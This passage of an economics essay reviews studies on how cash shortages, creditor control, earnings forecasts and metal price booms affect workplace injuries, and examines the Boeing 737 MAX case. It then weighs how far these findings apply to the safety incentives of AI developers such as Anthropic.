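Cohn and Wardlaw also estimate that each injury costs a company about $99,000, including higher wages for dangerous work and lost productivity, though they warn that the estimate depends on many assumptions. If the figure is roughly right, companies short of cash are giving up safety that would have benefited their own shareholders.

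Lenders can add to the pressure. When a company breaks the conditions of a loan, its creditors gain more control and can push for lower costs, and *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that safety then worsens. However, an earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt broke fewer safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the study's sample was small and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure workers without breaking a rule.

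### Injuries when companies just meet their forecasts

Investors can also put pressure on companies that have plenty of cash. When eBay's earnings per share for the last quarter of 2004 fell one cent short of analysts' forecasts, its share price dropped 22%. A manager who expects to fall slightly short has a strong reason to speed up work or postpone spending until the next quarter.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met or barely beat analysts' forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Their injury data cover individual workplaces from 2002 to 2011. About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or barely beat their forecasts, compared with about one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider, a trade publication. The injury rate was therefore roughly 12% higher at the companies that met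 or barely beat their forecasts.

Low profits can't easily explain this pattern, because companies that missed their forecasts also had fewer injuries. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts to spending that managers can easily postpone, which includes training and supervision. But companies weren't assigned to these groups at random. A rush of orders could bring a company up to its forecast and tire its workers without any manager deciding to neglect safety.

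Caskey and Ozel's own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), reports that the link is weaker in states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs more. In the earlier formula, companies in those states have a larger $L$, their share of the harm. The link is also weaker at companies with many government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record, and in industries with strong unions. The pressure to meet forecasts therefore seems to harm safety less when injuries cost the company more.

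Brigham Young University reports that Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their profits were far above or far below their targets. This partly conflicts with Rose's finding, which suggests that the least profitable airlines should have the most accidents. Both findings could be true if managers who can't reach a target gain nothing by skimping on safety that year, but a long shortage of money eventually harms maintenance.

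Attention from investors may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that safety is discussed more when those analysts question managers. The harm may therefore come from trying to meet a short-term target that is just within reach, while analysts' questions about safety may help prevent injuries.

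### When stopping for safety costs more

A boom gives a company more money for safety, but it also makes every hour of lost production more expensive. Suppose a safety check stops a mine long enough to lose ten tonnes of copper. If the price rises from $8,000 to $10,000 a tonne, the output lost to the same check is worth $100,000 instead of $80,000.

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, tested which effect is stronger in American metal mines. They combined world prices for 16 metals from 1983 to 2015 with the injury reports that every mine must file each quarter. American mines produce too little to move world prices, so price changes have causes unrelated to safety at those mines. When the Soviet Union broke up, for example, Russia sold large amounts of aluminium and the price fell.

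After a 10% rise in the price of its metal, a mine had about 1.5% more injuries per full-time worker. Government inspectors also found about 1.3% more violations of safety rules, which suggests that managers were neglecting safety as well as asking for more work. Serious injuries, which workers usually report, rose too, so the increase wasn't just a change in reporting. Mines also hired more people when prices rose, but new workers' inexperience can't fully explain the increase, because injuries rose among experienced workers too.

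Charles and colleagues then separated the effect of having more money from the effect of costlier interruptions by looking at companies that mine more than one metal. If a company owns a copper mine and a gold mine, a higher copper price gives it more cash to spend on both, but stopping the gold mine costs no more than before. Injuries fell at mines in the gold mine's position. More money alone therefore made mines safer, which fits Cohn and Wardlaw's results. But when a mine's own metal became more valuable, the higher cost of stopping outweighed that benefit.

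By the usual measures, safety can also cost more than it is worth. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied how coal mines changed after a disaster at another mine in the same state. In the second year after the disaster, accident rates were 18–80% lower, but productivity was also 11% lower. Using standard estimates of what people will pay to avoid death and injury, they calculated that the lost output was worth 2.51 times as much as the added safety. So society isn't always worse off when a company declines a safety measure.

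### The Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators have examined one of Boeing's decisions in detail, and their work shows how it was made, which statistics can't do. In December 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 that would burn less fuel, and airlines quickly ordered it. Boeing responded in 2011 by deciding to put new engines on its existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft.

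Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to the 737 MAX without simulator training. This training is expensive for airlines and takes pilots away from their routes, so avoiding it made the aircraft easier to sell. Boeing had reportedly agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per MAX if regulators required simulator training, which would total $200 million on 200 aircraft.

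The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could automatically push the nose down. Boeing didn't describe the software in the pilots' manual. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air crash killed 189 people in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157 in March 2019, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both cases, a wrong sensor reading had set off the software.

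A committee of the US House of Representatives spent 18 months investigating the Boeing 737 MAX. Its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), includes competitive pressure in its account of the aircraft's background. According to JURIST, the five main factors the committee identified include production pressures, faulty assumptions about the design and a culture of concealment. The committee also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" in its announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, but its main facts aren't in serious dispute.

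Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion, much of it for compensation to airlines and the added expense of slower production. Simulator training would have been worth $200 million to Boeing if it had reduced the chance of such a loss by just over one percentage point. This comparison leaves out sales that Boeing might have lost to Airbus, and the training would have helped only if it had taught pilots about the software.

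Unlike the most indebted companies Cohn and Wardlaw studied, Boeing wasn't short of money, since it was profitable throughout the MAX's development. Its incentive to avoid more training came from its rival and its customers. In the earlier formula, $G$ is the extra profit from customers who want a safety measure. It was negative here because at least one customer would have paid less for an aircraft that needed more training.

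The case shows that a company can badly misjudge its own interest, but not how often this happens, because manufacturers that take similar risks without a crash attract far less attention.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The pressure from investors looks similar. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, analysts will compare its results with their forecasts every quarter. Suppose a developer expects to miss analysts' forecasts by $200 million and has a new model that would bring in an extra $130 million a week. Releasing the model two weeks earlier would close the gap, and an obvious way to do that would be to cut two weeks of testing. Caskey and Ozel's results suggest that the temptation is greatest in a quarter like this.

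Speed matters to AI developers much as output matters to mine operators. Rising demand gives a developer more money for safety research, but it also makes each week of delay more expensive and each chip more valuable. The results from mining suggest that growing revenue won't necessarily make developers safer.

AI developers may have weaker incentives to protect people than airlines or mines do. Miners can ask for higher wages for dangerous work, and passengers and insurers can penalise an airline with a bad record. If a developer's agents break into a hospital's computers, the patients may have no dealings with the developer. The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer parallel to this than the injury studies are, because the passengers who died were the airlines' customers, not Boeing's.

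But AI has no accident records comparable to those behind these studies. Rose had 726 observations, each covering one airline for one year, with an average of 1.3 accidents per observation. Five frontier developers would take about 145 years to supply as many observations. Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as an AI accident, and they would depend on companies to disclose the ones that outsiders can't see. Savage, an economist who studies transport safety, finds that even airlines rarely compete openly on safety, though their crashes are public.

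The older industries also differ from AI in having established regulators. Inspectors visit American surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times, and an airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified it. No American agency has to approve a frontier model before its release. If close supervision explains why large airlines' accidents didn't vary with their profits, financial pressure could have a larger effect on AI developers. The MAX shows that supervision can fail when the regulator relies too much on the company.

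The large airlines in Rose's incident data had average operating margins of about 2% between 1981 and 1986, and the small ones lost money on average. Anthropic, by contrast, has large cash reserves, so a lack of money probably isn't holding back its safety work. The evidence from mining, where stopping costs more in a boom, probably fits such a company better than the evidence about debt. That could change if demand fell, because Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips and servers it has committed to rent. Smaller developers that depend on their next round of funding may already be closer to the indebted companies that Cohn and Wardlaw studied.
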